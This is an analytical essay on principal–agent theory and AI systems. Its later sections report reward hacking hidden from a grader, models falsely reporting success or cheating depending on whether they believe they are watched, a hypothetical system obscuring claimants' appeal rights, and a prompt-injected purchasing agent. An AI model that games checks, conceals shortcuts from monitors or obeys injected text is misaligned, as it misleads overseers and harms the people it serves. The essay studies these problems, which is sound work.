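# Whether agency slack without self-interest amounts to holding power

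## Delegation, discretion and the question of who holds power

In a principal–agent relationship, one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, who makes decisions on the principal's behalf. Examples include shareholders and managers, clients and lawyers, and a parliament and the ministry that carries out its laws. Agents often depart from what their principals want. Economists and political scientists have studied why for half a century, and their usual explanation is that agents have interests of their own.

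Governments and companies now delegate the same kinds of task to AI systems, often without anyone reviewing individual decisions. The word "agent" here covers anyone or anything that does a delegated task, and implies neither a mind nor interests. AI systems also depart from what their principals want, but seldom because of anything like a manager's wish for an easier life. A system may make a mistake, it may have learned to pursue a measurable stand-in for the real objective, or training may have given it an aim that nobody specified. It is an open question whether this kind of latitude amounts to power, and whether that power would belong to the system, to the people who built or installed it, or to nobody.

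### The principal–agent relationship

The standard definition of an agency relationship comes from *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), a paper on the owners and managers of companies. It describes a contract under which one or more persons (the principal) engage another (the agent) to perform a service for them and delegate some authority to decide. If both parties are "utility maximizers", meaning that each tries to get the most of what they value, the agent will not always act in the principal's best interests. Jensen and Meckling open with an earlier version of this worry from Adam Smith, who in 1776 expected "negligence and profusion" from company directors because they managed other people's money.

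Ross (1973) had already stated the problem mathematically. The agent chooses an act *a* from a set *A* of feasible acts with uncertain payoffs. The agent values the possible payoffs by a utility function *G*, and the principal values them by another, *U*. The agent picks the act with the highest expected *G*, and the problem arises when the principal would prefer a different act because it has a higher expected *U*. *G* represents the agent's interests, so without it the model doesn't predict what the agent will do.

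Conflicting goals would matter little if the principal could see everything. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Agency Theory*, a review of the field, says that an agency problem arises when the goals conflict and the principal finds it difficult or expensive to verify what the agent is doing. Economists divide what the principal cannot see into hidden action and hidden information, as Arrow (1984) suggested in *The Economics of Agency*. In Eisenhardt's example of hidden action, a research scientist works on a private project in company time, and the material is too complex for management to tell. In the example of hidden information, the scientist claims at the job interview an expertise that the employer cannot judge. Software raises the same difficulties. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that a user may not know whether a general-purpose AI assistant can handle a specialised business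 task, and may be unable to tell afterwards whether it did the task well and ethically.

Principals take precautions, and precautions cost money. Jensen and Meckling count three agency costs:

- Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and steering the agent. They include budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as inspection.
- Bonding costs are what the agent spends on guarantees, either that it will not do certain harmful things or that it will compensate the principal if it does.
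- Residual loss is the money value of whatever gap remains between the agent's decisions and those that would have served the principal best, once both sides have monitored and bonded as much as is worth their while.

A principal who checked every decision to eliminate the residual loss would often spend more than the checks saved, and might as well have done the job alone. Some departure from the principal's wishes is therefore normal in a delegation that works. Jensen and Meckling thought the problem very general. They found it in universities, cooperatives, unions and government bureaus, and saw agency costs even in co-writing their own paper.

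### Discretion, autonomy and slack

Political scientists adopted the theory to study how legislatures control bureaucracies and how states control international organisations, and they needed more precise terms. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, which the principal must be able to revoke. Under this definition, the US Congress is not the president's principal merely because it can impeach the president. It becomes one when it authorises the president to design environmental regulations and can later take that authority back.

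A principal deliberately grants discretion by stating a goal and leaving the means to the agent. A commander who tells a lieutenant to take a hill grants much more discretion than one who orders a frontal assault at noon. Autonomy is the range of independent action that remains to the agent once the principal's screening, monitoring and sanctions are in place, and it is a by-product of imperfect control. An agent can have a lot of discretion but little autonomy. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to inspect and how to gather evidence, but the United States and other members of the Security Council pressed them so constantly for specific results that, in the judgement of Hawkins and colleagues, they had little autonomy.

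Agency slack, by contrast, is actual conduct: independent action by the agent that the principal does not want. An agent with wide autonomy may use all of it in the principal's service and show no slack at all. Hawkins and colleagues describe two main forms. In shirking, the agent minimises the effort it makes for the principal. In slippage, it shifts policy away from the outcome the principal prefers and "toward its own preferences". The harm to the principal is the agency loss, meaning how much worse the principal fares than if the agent had done exactly what the principal wanted. (Hawkins and colleagues also count the costs of contracting and supervision under that name.)

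Only some of these definitions involve the agent's motives. Under the general definition of slack, the action need only be independent and unwanted. Slippage includes a motive, because policy has to move toward something the agent prefers. Shirking implies one, since only an agent who finds effort a burden has a reason to save it. Hawkins and colleagues stress that the approach doesn't require selfish agents, and that theorists may assign agents any preferences, including altruistic ones. But theorists do assign some preferences, and neither shirking nor slippage obviously describes the unwanted results that an agent with none can produce.

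### A benefits office

Suppose a benefits office lets an AI system decide 10,000 claims a month. Staff check a random 2% of the decisions, or 200. The other 9,800 take effect without any official having read the file. The office is the principal and the system is the agent. The entitlement rules set the goal, and the system has discretion over how to interpret the evidence, such as whether two addresses on a form point to fraud or a recent move. The checkers' salaries are a monitoring cost. Bonding is harder to identify, because the system has nothing of its own to pledge. The vendor might offer a warranty, but the guarantee would then come from the vendor rather than the system.

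Suppose also that 300 of the 10,000 decisions go against what the office wants. Some refuse people who qualify, and others pay people who do not. On average, the random check catches six of them and leaves 294 standing. The same numbers can have different causes.

In variant A, the system's wrong decisions have nothing in common. It misreads a date in one file and overlooks a letter in another.

In variant B the system favours claims that resemble quickly closed files. Its developers trained it on past cases in which quick closure and sound decisions tended to go together, and it learned to rely on features associated with quick closure. It will approve a claimant with one employer and tidy payslips, but may not approve one with three part-time jobs and a missing form, even if that person is entitled under the rules.

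In variant C, the system pursues a stable aim that nobody gave it. Its wrong decisions serve that aim, and when the office rewrites the form or a new type of claim comes in, the system makes different decisions that still serve the same aim.

A claimant whom the system wrongly refuses cannot tell the three variants apart, and a staff member with six faulty files probably cannot either. All three fit the general definition of slack if a mistake counts as independent action. Variant B looks a little like shirking because the system handles easy files well, but it does not save itself any effort. Only variant C resembles slippage, and only if an aim that arose in training counts as a preference.

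### Power-to and power-over

Philosophers commonly distinguish two senses of power. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Power-over is a relation between parties. In the version that goes back to the political scientist Robert Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, uses a wider version, in which A can also act directly on how B's life goes. Breaking someone's arm is an exercise of power in this sense even if the victim does nothing differently afterwards, and so is refusing someone's benefits. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that the two senses are aspects of a single concept of social power, but a claimant's complaint concerns power-over on either view. Such power need not be harmful. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example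 of an honourable basketball coach who has power over the players without disempowering anyone, deciding on training and positions with the team's consent and for the players' good.

The benefits office had power over its claimants before it installed the system. The dispute is about whether the system now holds that power itself or is an instrument through which another party exercises it.

### Two rival arguments

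The instrument argument leaves the power with people:

1. Agency slack is the agent's pursuit of its own interests in place of the principal's.
2. An AI system has no interests of its own, so it cannot slack.
3. An agent holds power of its own, beyond what it passes on for its principal, only if it can slack.
4. Therefore an AI system holds no power. It transmits the power of the people behind it, or garbles it.

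Sparks and Jayaram (2022) supply much of the material for this position in *Rule by Automation*, where they write that automated systems have neither wills nor intentions and are "merely a tool". Whose tool a system is depends on the arrangements around it. A bank's loan algorithm that customers cannot contest carries out the bankers' will, while a system under proper public control could serve public purposes. The hope that a machine without interests will serve without corruption has also reached practical politics. CEPA, a think tank on European policy, reported that Albania was building a chatbot, Diella, to serve as minister for public procurement, and that Prime Minister Edi Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption".

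The control argument starts from what happens to the claimants:

1. To hold power over people is to be able to settle what they do or what happens to them.
2. Whoever or whatever settles such outcomes, with no effective check by anyone else, has that ability itself.
3. What moves the one who settles them makes no difference, whether it is greed, duty, a fault or a pattern learned in training.
4. AI systems settle many outcomes unchecked, as with the 9,800 claims.
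5. Therefore those systems hold power over the people concerned.

Lazar comes close to this conclusion. When an organisation uses AI to help allocate welfare or housing, he holds that the organisation exercises the power, and he allows that a system applying pre-programmed rules may be only a tool. But he thinks a system perhaps exercises power itself if its programming derives from its own learning and it works at a speed and scale beyond the effective control of its makers and users. His rough test for exercising power is whether A can substantially affect B, is able to do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control.

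Almost every premise of the instrument argument is disputed. The definition of slack as self-interested conduct is narrower than the general one in Hawkins and colleagues. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call the misalignment of AI systems "technically induced rather than motivational", and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces residual loss to sources that involve no conflict of interest. A defender of the argument can answer that these cases involve loss but not slack. That answer preserves the definition, but the argument then depends entirely on the link between slack and power. The basketball coach is a problem for that link, because the coach serves the team faithfully and still has power over it.

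Legal scholars around 2000 were sure that AI systems had no interests. Margaret Jane Radin observed that computers do not embezzle, and Anthony Bellia that a bot is not a utility maximizer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) still calls it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and likens them to markets and bureaucracies. Kolt notes that the older remarks predate modern AI agents by decades, and finds the evidence of self-interest in current systems limited but growing. Variant C illustrates the disagreement, because it is unclear whether a stable aim is enough to count as an interest or whether something must also be at stake for the system.

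The control argument is weakest where it ignores the power-holder's motives. A flood determines what happens to people, but hardly anyone would say that it holds power over them. Lazar reserves power for agents for roughly this reason, though Abizadeh (2025) defends forms of power that do not operate through anyone's intentional actions. Variant A is difficult for the control argument, which has to treat it exactly like variant C because the same 9,800 decisions go unchecked, even though variant A's scattered mistakes look more like the effects of a flood than an exercise of power.

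"Unchecked" is also ambiguous. The office chose to check 2% of the claims, and perhaps it could check all of them next month or switch the system off. If so, it may have kept control that it does not use. If not, it may have only formal authority, the right to decide, while real authority over the decisions lies elsewhere, though not necessarily with the system. Someone who accepts that the system has no interests and cannot hold power, but denies that an office controls decisions it never sees and could not correct, will conclude that nobody holds power over the 9,800 unchecked claims.

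## Agency loss when nobody is self-interested

According to the instrument argument, an AI system cannot slack because it has no interests of its own. Well before today's AI systems existed, scholars of management and economics doubted that slack requires self-interest even in human agents.

### Honest agents and shared goals

Agency theory usually explains a manager's poor decisions by what the manager gains from them. In *The principal's other problems*, Hendry (2002) instead assumed that agents are honest and dutiful, and asked what the theory would then predict. Two problems remain, both named in the paper's subtitle. A willing agent may not be good enough at the job (honest incompetence), and a principal may be unable to state fully what the job should achieve (the specification of objectives). Hendry still reached nearly all the predictions that the standard theory derives from self-interest.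 He suggested that many effects usually attributed to self-interest come from the agency relationship itself.

An owner who suspects a manager of laziness will set budgets, ask for reports and keep the largest decisions, and so, probably, will one who fully trusts the manager's motives but doubts his judgement. Someone who sees only these controls cannot tell which worry led to them, so agency theory's success in predicting them is weak evidence that managers are selfish.

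Hendry's agents do have interests, though. An honest manager draws a salary and would like to keep the job, but doesn't pursue these things at the owner's expense. An AI system with no interests at all is further from the standard case, but the argument still applies because incompetence and vague instructions cause trouble whatever the agent stands to gain.

Agency loss can result from gaps in information as well as competence. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that a principal who knows less than the agent may get unwanted results even if their incentives are identical.

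Economists have a separate theory, called team theory, for groups whose members all want the same outcome. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set it out in a 1972 book. The members observe different things, and communication is costly. Economists use the theory to work out who should observe what, who should tell whom, and how each member should act on what they know. Incentive pay has no role, because the members already share a goal. The team can still do worse than one person with all the information would.

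### One loss with several causes

The size of a loss is weak evidence about motives, as a small model shows. Suppose the benefits office also decides how many hours of home help each disabled claimant receives per week. The ideal number averages 10 and varies between claimants with a standard deviation of three hours (a variance of 9). Let the loss in each case be the square of the gap between the hours awarded and the ideal, so one large mistake counts for more than several small ones. If the office gives everyone 10 hours, its average loss is 9.

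The office could instead delegate to an agent that looks at each case. Let *b* be the agent's bias, meaning the average gap between its awards and the ideal, and let *v* be the variance of the gap around that average. The mean of a squared quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance, so:

average loss = *b*² + *v*

Delegation is better than the fixed rule whenever this comes to less than 9. The office might choose among four agents:

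- A self-seeking clerk awards everyone two hours too many, because satisfied claimants don't appeal and appeals make work for him (*b* = 2, *v* = 0).
- An error-prone system is right on average, but its awards scatter around the ideal with a standard deviation of two hours (*b* = 0, *v* = 4).
- A proxy-following system learned from past awards that drew no appeal, and it also gives everyone two hours too many (*b* = 2, *v* = 0).
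- An under-informed system makes the best possible use of the claim form, but some of what determines a claimant's needs appears only in a home visitor's notes, which never reach it. The form accounts for 5 of the 9 units of variance and the notes for the other 4 (*b* = 0, *v* = 4).

Each agent loses 4, so the agency loss is 4 whichever one the office picks. The office would be right to employ any of them, since the fixed rule loses 9. The last agent is a good team member in Marschak and Radner's sense. It has the office's own objective and makes no mistakes with the information it has.

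An audit can distinguish some of these cases. If an expert works out the ideal award for 25 of each agent's claimants, the average gap will be two hours for the clerk and the proxy-following system, and usually within 0.8 hours of zero for the other two. Auditing more files won't distinguish the clerk from the system, because they make the same awards until circumstances change. If the office moves appeals to another department, for example, the clerk no longer has a reason to be generous, but the system keeps adding two hours until its developers retrain it.

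The cause matters because the office has to choose a remedy. It could cut the agent's pay for inaccurate awards, take two hours off every award, average the awards of four agents of the same kind, or pass on the home visitor's notes. The table gives the average loss under each remedy.

| Agent | No remedy | Pay penalty | Two hours off | Average of four | Notes passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
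| Self-seeking clerk | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Error-prone system | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Proxy-following system | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Under-informed system | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The pay penalty changes the clerk's awards but not the systems', because the systems receive no pay. Suppose each excess hour saves the clerk trouble worth 4, while his unease about overpaying equals the square of the excess. An excess of *g* hours is then worth 4*g* − *g*² to him, which is greatest at *g* = 2. If the office docks his pay by a further *g*², he maximises 4*g* − 2*g*² by choosing *g* = 1, which reduces the loss to 1.

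Deducting two hours from every award fully corrects the proxy-following system, at least until someone retrains it on the new appeals record. The deduction doesn't work on the clerk, who hears about it and adds two more hours to compensate. This difference could help distinguish a learned proxy from an emergent goal. A system like variant C in the earlier example, whose decisions keep serving the same aim after a change of procedure, might compensate for the deduction as the clerk does.

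Averaging reduces scatter less when the errors are correlated. Four copies of one model would tend to make errors on the same files, and if those errors have a correlation of 0.5, the loss after averaging is 2.5, compared with 1 for independent errors. Averaging doesn't help the under-informed systems, because all four lack the same notes.

### Honest disagreement

An agent's beliefs can also bias it. Van den Steen (2005), in *Too Motivated?*, studied principals and agents with differing priors, who start from different beliefs and openly disagree about the best course of action. He found that the agent's motivation to do well can then be harmful, because a strongly motivated agent is more likely to follow its own view and disobey.

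The home-help example can be adapted to show that a bonus for good results, which seems close to the penalty that restrained the clerk, can produce slack where there was none. A caseworker sincerely believes that claimants need two hours more than the office thinks, and that each time she obeys the office she causes a loss of 4. The office pays her *w* for every unit of loss she avoids, as measured by how claimants fare, and she expects a disciplinary penalty of 6 if she disobeys. She disobeys when 4*w* is greater than 6, so she follows her instructions if *w* = 1 but awards the extra hours if *w* = 2.

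Van den Steen concluded that agents who work under authority will have low-powered incentive pay, meaning pay that varies little with results. He also found that intrinsically motivated agents, who care about the work for its own sake, are more likely to disobey. This is a problem for the claim that slack is the pursuit of self-interest, because the agent who cares most about the task may be the one who departs furthest from instructions. The caseworker's conduct is slack even if she is right about what claimants need, because the definition depends on what the principal wants.

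Differences of belief between principal and agent need not cause agency loss. Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) analysed delegation to an agent who must spend effort or money to learn about the options. Such an agent tends to look for information that supports what he already believes, which is called confirmatory learning. They showed that a principal can benefit when the agent's beliefs differ from the principal's own, so a principal who hired only like-minded agents could do worse.

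### From human agents to AI systems

Research on AI applies the same ideas to a different problem. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?* that economists assume principal and agent have different goals and ask which incentives will make the agent do what the principal wants, whereas AI developers have to supply the agent's goals. In their account, the principal works out what it wants and conveys this to the agent, which then turns the goal into actions. Delegation can fail at any of these three steps. In one of their examples, a developer who sincerely wants to avoid racial bias leaves race out of the data for a résumé-screening algorithm. The algorithm has nothing to gain from the bias but still picks it up from names, addresses and schools.

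Korinek and Balwit nevertheless see a deep equivalence between the two problems. An employer cannot reprogram a worker's dislike of hard work, so he uses incentives to get round it, much as a programmer writes workarounds for clumsy old software. In both cases the principal tries to get the desired behaviour despite a fixed feature of the agent. This explains why the clerk and the proxy-following system can have the same bias in the model, but their remedies are not interchangeable, because the clerk will adjust to a workaround that he notices.

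Wuttke and colleagues examined the fit more systematically for AI in government. They took six assumptions of the standard principal–agent model and argued that each applies to AI systems:

- The agent's actions affect the principal's outcomes. An AI system that reviews tax returns or flags welfare fraud plainly does this.
- The principal cannot observe the actions directly. The opacity of many AI systems makes the difficulty worse.
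- The agent is self-interested and may shirk. Wuttke and colleagues replace this with misalignment that comes from biased data, faulty specification or poorly defined objectives.
- A single principal sets the terms. In a democracy, policymakers and senior administrators decide whether and how to use the system.
- Both sides know the rules, and the agent optimises rationally. An AI system optimises within limits that its developers set, but managers may not foresee what it will do in new situations.
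- The principal can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Here vendors and existing infrastructure constrain the government, and so does the loss of staff who could do the work themselves.

The match is looser than they suggest. The last item describes a way governments often fall short of the assumption. The third replaces the assumption with something else. Standard results about incentive pay depend on the agent responding to pay, so they do not carry over to an agent who is merely misaligned. Results about monitoring carry over better, since a principal can inspect decisions whatever caused them.

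*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* bases a similar view of remedies on three sources of residual loss: a specification gap, an information gap, and hidden action. The specification gap arises because nobody can write down an objective completely, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. The information gap arises when the agent acts on material that the principal never sees and would have rejected.

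The book illustrates these gaps with an imaginary purchasing agent at a manufacturer. A vendor's catalogue page contains text telling the reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. The self-interest in this story belongs to whoever put the text on the page. The agent gains nothing from the orders, and paying it a bonus for good purchases would not have helped. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the company can only review what the agent does and build in constraints on what it can do.

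How much to review then becomes a question of cost. The book proposes a formula in which *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of reviewing one action and *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action. A further term, β, reflects how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is:

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + β*a*)

When *h* is smaller than *c*, the cost is lowest at *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2β*h*), as long as that lies between 0 and 1. The formula has no term for what the agent wants. The book uses β = 1.5 as an illustration, and nobody has estimated β from a real deployment. If β is 1.5, the benefits office's practice of checking 2% of claims minimises the cost only if an average unreviewed decision does about a quarter as much harm as a review costs. If a review costs £20, that harm is about £5 per decision, or about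 £170 per wrong decision, since 3% of the decisions are wrong. A wrongly refused claimant could easily lose more than that.

Losses also build up when agents delegate to other agents. In the book's calculation, if each handover loses 3% of the principal's remaining intent, a chain of five agents loses about 14% of the original and a chain of ten about 26%. This too is only a model, but the losses in it can occur even if every agent faithfully follows the instructions it received.

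Kolt points out that pay-for-performance schemes rely on an agent's self-interest, which an AI agent arguably lacks. Developers might one day be able to build some in, but Kolt warns that this could be counterproductive, since an agent that pursued its own financial interests might create the conflict that agency law exists to manage. Kolt adds that the agent's problem is often a lack of competence rather than motivation.

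In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) claims that divergence does not require psychological self-interest. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, but one of its examples shows divergence caused by misjudgment, without ignorance or a rival aim. A personal assistant notices a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of messages about a school event and a health alert because its user has not moved for hours. If it interrupts with the wrong one first, it has misjudged what matters to the user despite noticing all three.

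*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) looks at systems in which one AI agent hands subtasks to others and combines their answers. It recommends using the principal–agent framework when information is unequal and goals conflict, and it counts aims that emerge in training, such as self-preservation, as a source of conflict. Its evidence includes scheming, in which AI agents covertly pursue goals that their principals do not share. The paper is compatible with the claim that agency loss can occur without conflict, because it describes when the framework applies and does not show that loss occurs only under those conditions. But an office cannot assume that all its systems will be as passive as the proxy-following one, because a scheming system, like the clerk, might anticipate the office's corrections.

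### Agency rents

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about how well economic models of slack apply to AI systems that become very capable. Christiano had described a future in which machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, at the expense of what they care about, and also produces systems that seek influence and may eventually cause a sudden breakdown. Hanson read this as a claim about agency rents, the gains that an agent can extract because the principal cannot monitor it perfectly. He objected that the economic literature gives no reason to expect rents so large that people would end up worse off, let alone catastrophically so.

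Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario needs such rents. He replied that it does not. AI systems could collect ordinary rents while people grew richer in absolute terms, much as Americans may gain from China's growth. The danger was that people's share of influence over the future would shrink, and that a conflict with the enriched AI systems might follow. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the scenario is consistent with the economic literature, which barely covers its most worrying part. Economists study how large a rent an agent can extract, but not what the agent does with it afterwards. If an employee spends her wages on a gun and later shoots her employer, no model of agency rents would count the employer's loss.

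Carlier and Davidson thought that new models could at least estimate the size of the rents. Complex tasks that are hard to monitor tend to raise rents, while competition tends to lower them. AI systems are easy to copy, so there might be plenty of competitors.

They were more doubtful about another scenario, in which a very capable system pursues a badly specified goal in a way nobody anticipated. Most principal–agent models assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent, which rules out this danger. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is just as easy to model a principal who doesn't. For example, a principal might reward cuts in carbon dioxide, thinking only of carbon capture, when another chemical reaction would achieve the cuts and indirectly kill everyone. The principal would then have created an incentive to kill everyone. This conclusion follows so directly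 from the assumption that economists have seen little reason to study it.

Other features of the models also transfer poorly. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the agent reasons better than the principal. Results often depend on a model's details, and most models assume that someone can enforce the contract, which may not be true if the agent is very powerful. Carlier and Davidson worried less about the assumption that agents work for pay, since a system might value something else, such as computing power, that could replace a wage.

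Whether the agent collects anything matters for the link between slack and power. The home-help agents cause equal losses but differ in what they collect. The clerk gets a rent in the form of trouble saved. The proxy-following system gives the benefit to claimants, who each receive two extra hours of help. The error-prone system's mistakes give one claimant too much and another too little, and the system keeps nothing. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems gain influence because rents make them rich. A system that collects no rent cannot gain influence in that way, however large the loss to its principal.

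Lacking interests therefore does not prevent a system from slacking, at least in the general sense of the word, so the instrument argument is mistaken on this point. This helps the control argument less than it might seem, because its opponents said only that an agent must be capable of slack to hold power, not that slack is enough. A payroll program with a rounding error costs its owner money every month, but nobody would say that this gives it power over the staff.

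## Errors, learned proxies and emergent goals

The payroll program's rounding error is one kind of divergence, which is any difference between what an agent does and what its principal wants. AI systems diverge in at least three ways, and each variant of the benefits office illustrates one of them:

- In variant A the system makes scattered errors and follows no other standard instead.
- In variant B it follows a learned proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended objective.
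- In variant C it has an emergent goal, a stable aim that arose in training without anyone specifying it and that the system pursues across situations.

The distinction is only useful if people can apply it to real systems.

### Telling the sources apart

The test needs a long series of decisions, and it works best if the office can change the circumstances and watch what happens.

| Source | Do the departures share a direction? | Do they persist in new situations? | Does the system find another route if the office blocks one? |
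|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | No | No, new and unrelated errors appear | No |
| Learned proxy | Yes | Where the features it relies on are present | No |
| Emergent goal | Yes, toward the aim | Yes, though the decisions may look different | Yes |

Suppose the developers of the proxy-following home-help system trained a second system on the same records, and it is just as generous, but only because it has acquired the aim of keeping appeals low. If awards were accurate, 80 in 1,000 claimants would appeal. Only 50 do under either system, so an auditor finds that both depart from accurate awards in the same direction.

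The office then puts both systems in charge of wheelchair grants, where people appeal mainly because of delays. The first system is generous with wheelchairs too, which doesn't reduce appeals. The second decides quickly and carelessly, so its decisions differ greatly from its home-help awards but serve the same aim of keeping appeals low.

Finally, the office blocks the generous route by capping every home-help award at the correct number of hours. Under the first system, appeals return to 80 in 1,000. Under the second they reach only 55, because that system also drafts the decision letters and starts to word them so that the right of appeal is hard to find. The cap should have restored 30 appeals per 1,000, but the second system's letters prevented 25 of them.

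The office must not retrain the systems during this last check. Training keeps whatever changes score well, so it can produce a new way of reaching an old result even in a system that has no aims, much as bacteria become resistant to a drug without trying to.

The check can also mislead. A system with many learned habits might happen to have one that suits the new circumstances, and a system with a stable aim might recognise the check and behave well until it is over. The categories can overlap too. A low appeal rate is a stand-in for good awards, so the second system's goal began as a proxy. The two systems still differ, because the first repeats a habit that used to go with few appeals, while the second uses whatever means will keep appeals low.

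### Why shared errors act like a policy

The direction of the departures matters more as the number of decisions grows. Suppose 10,000 people receive home help and the ideal awards average 10 hours, or 100,000 hours a week in total. Let each award have an error with variance σ² = 4, as for the error-prone system in the earlier loss model, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors in any two awards. For *n* awards:

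variance of the average error = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is 4/10,000, or 0.0004. The average award is then typically within a few hundredths of an hour of the ideal. A constant bias of two hours doesn't shrink, however many claims the system decides.

Copies of one model fall between these cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 2.0002, about half the original variance. Errors from quirks of individual files average out, but errors from something all the copies share, such as a gap in their training data, remain. Nobody knows the direction of this shared error before training, but after training it is a fixed number and works just like a bias.

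If a staff of 100 caseworkers decided 100 claims each, their personal habits might produce the same correlation of 0.5 within each person's awards but none between different people's awards. The variance of the average would then be 2/100 + 2/10,000, or 0.0202.

| Who decides | Typical gap in the average award | Typical gap in the weekly total |
|---|---|---|
| System with independent errors | 0.02 hours | 200 hours |
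| 100 caseworkers with different habits | 0.14 hours | 1,400 hours |
| Copies of one model, correlation 0.5 | 1.4 hours | 14,000 hours |
| System with a bias of two hours | 2 hours | 20,000 hours |

The average loss per claimant is 4 in every row. If an office replaced its caseworkers with one model, individual awards would be as accurate as before, but the scheme as a whole would typically miss its target by ten times as much. A minister who wanted to add 14,000 hours a week would have to tell the caseworkers to award about 1.4 hours more, but copies of one model can produce the same change without any instruction.

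Shared mistakes can also fall mainly on one group. In the original example, the system got 300 of 10,000 decisions wrong. Suppose 600 of the claimants have several part-time jobs. If the errors were spread at random, they would affect about 18 of these people. A system that relied on tidy payslips might instead make 250 of its 300 mistakes in this group, and so wrongly refuse more than 40% of its members. A written rule against people with several jobs would have much the same effect.

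A claimant also cannot easily get around the error by applying again. If a system wrongly refuses 3% of entitled people at random, about one in 1,100 would be refused twice in a row. If the refusal comes from a shared flaw, a second application fails for the same reason as the first, and so does one to a neighbouring office that uses the same model. People usually associate such effects with a policy, but nobody adopted this one, and perhaps nobody can give a reason for it.

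### A fault at Knight Capital

Ordinary software can repeat a mistake in this way without having learned anything. On 1 August 2012 a fault in an automated order router cost the American trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. According to the US markets regulator, the SEC (2013), Knight had moved a section of the router's code in 2005, which broke a function that the firm no longer meant to use but had left in place. In late July 2012 the firm installed new code incorrectly. In a legal case brief, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Feldman adds that a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers and that no other technician checked.

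When the market opened, certain orders triggered the broken function, and the router could not detect when it had filled them. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight was left with unwanted positions worth several billion dollars. Before trading began, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and did not act on them that day.

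These mistakes all went in the same direction, since the router kept sending orders when it should have stopped. A consistent direction therefore isn't enough to distinguish a repeated fault from a learned proxy. The router's history shows that this was a fault, because engineers had written its code and nobody had trained it to pursue a stand-in for anything. The fault also appeared only when particular orders reached the old code, and nothing in the SEC's account suggests that the router would have found another way to overtrade. A trained system's history is harder to interpret, and a repeated fault and a learned proxy can look the same in its behavior.

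The SEC held Knight responsible for the failure, charging the firm with lacking adequate safeguards, including a control to compare orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight paid $12 million to settle without admitting or denying the findings.

### Proxies in training

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The score is always a stand-in for what the developers want. A model engages in reward hacking when it earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

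Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an example of a proxy that developers created while trying to discourage shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main figures. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the pressure against shortcuts also applied to the reasoning the model writes before answering. Over the run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

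These percentages are shares of the hacks, so the number of unmentioned hacks grew by more than their share did. If the total increased by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, with the unmentioned ones rising from about 11 to 46 and the others falling from 89 to 80.

In a comparable run, after Google had stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking. Google wanted fewer shortcuts, but a model could also avoid the penalty by taking a shortcut without mentioning it.

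The model seems to have turned to silent hacks once Google penalised the ones it discussed openly, but this doesn't show that it had an emergent goal of concealment. Google was still training the model at the time, and reinforcement learning would favour silent hacks whether or not the model aimed to conceal anything. To test for such a goal, researchers would have to stop training, tell the model about a new penalty and see whether it began to hide something else.

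*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes how, as reinforcement learning to improve a model's capabilities went on, the model gave more weight to hints about what would earn reward and less to direct instructions. One would expect this of a learned proxy. But a contributor to the post's discussion argued that researchers cannot yet tell whether a real model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and that the second would be much more worrying.

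Other experiments have tried to separate habits from more flexible behaviour. *Why do models task game* (2026) examines cases in which a model only appears to finish a task, for example by falsely reporting success. In one experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a program draw charts faster without changing how they looked. It was supposed to submit the work only if it succeeded, but the automatic checks tested neither speed nor appearance. The researchers found that the model's beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability and whether partial success earned points influenced whether it cheated.

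A crude habit would not respond to circumstances in this way. Some models also kept improving their work after learning that nobody needed any more of it, or overrode explicit instructions to undo it. These results count against a simple proxy and suggest something closer to a goal. But the evidence is limited, because the detailed example in the chart experiment came from a behaviour that occurred in only 2 of 77 runs, and the researchers don't claim to know how much cheating in general depends on beliefs about oversight.

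A model's own account of itself often doesn't explain why it misreported its work. Before doing so, it typically wrote only that it would summarise what it had done, which is consistent with both deliberate deception and a habit of writing cheerful summaries.

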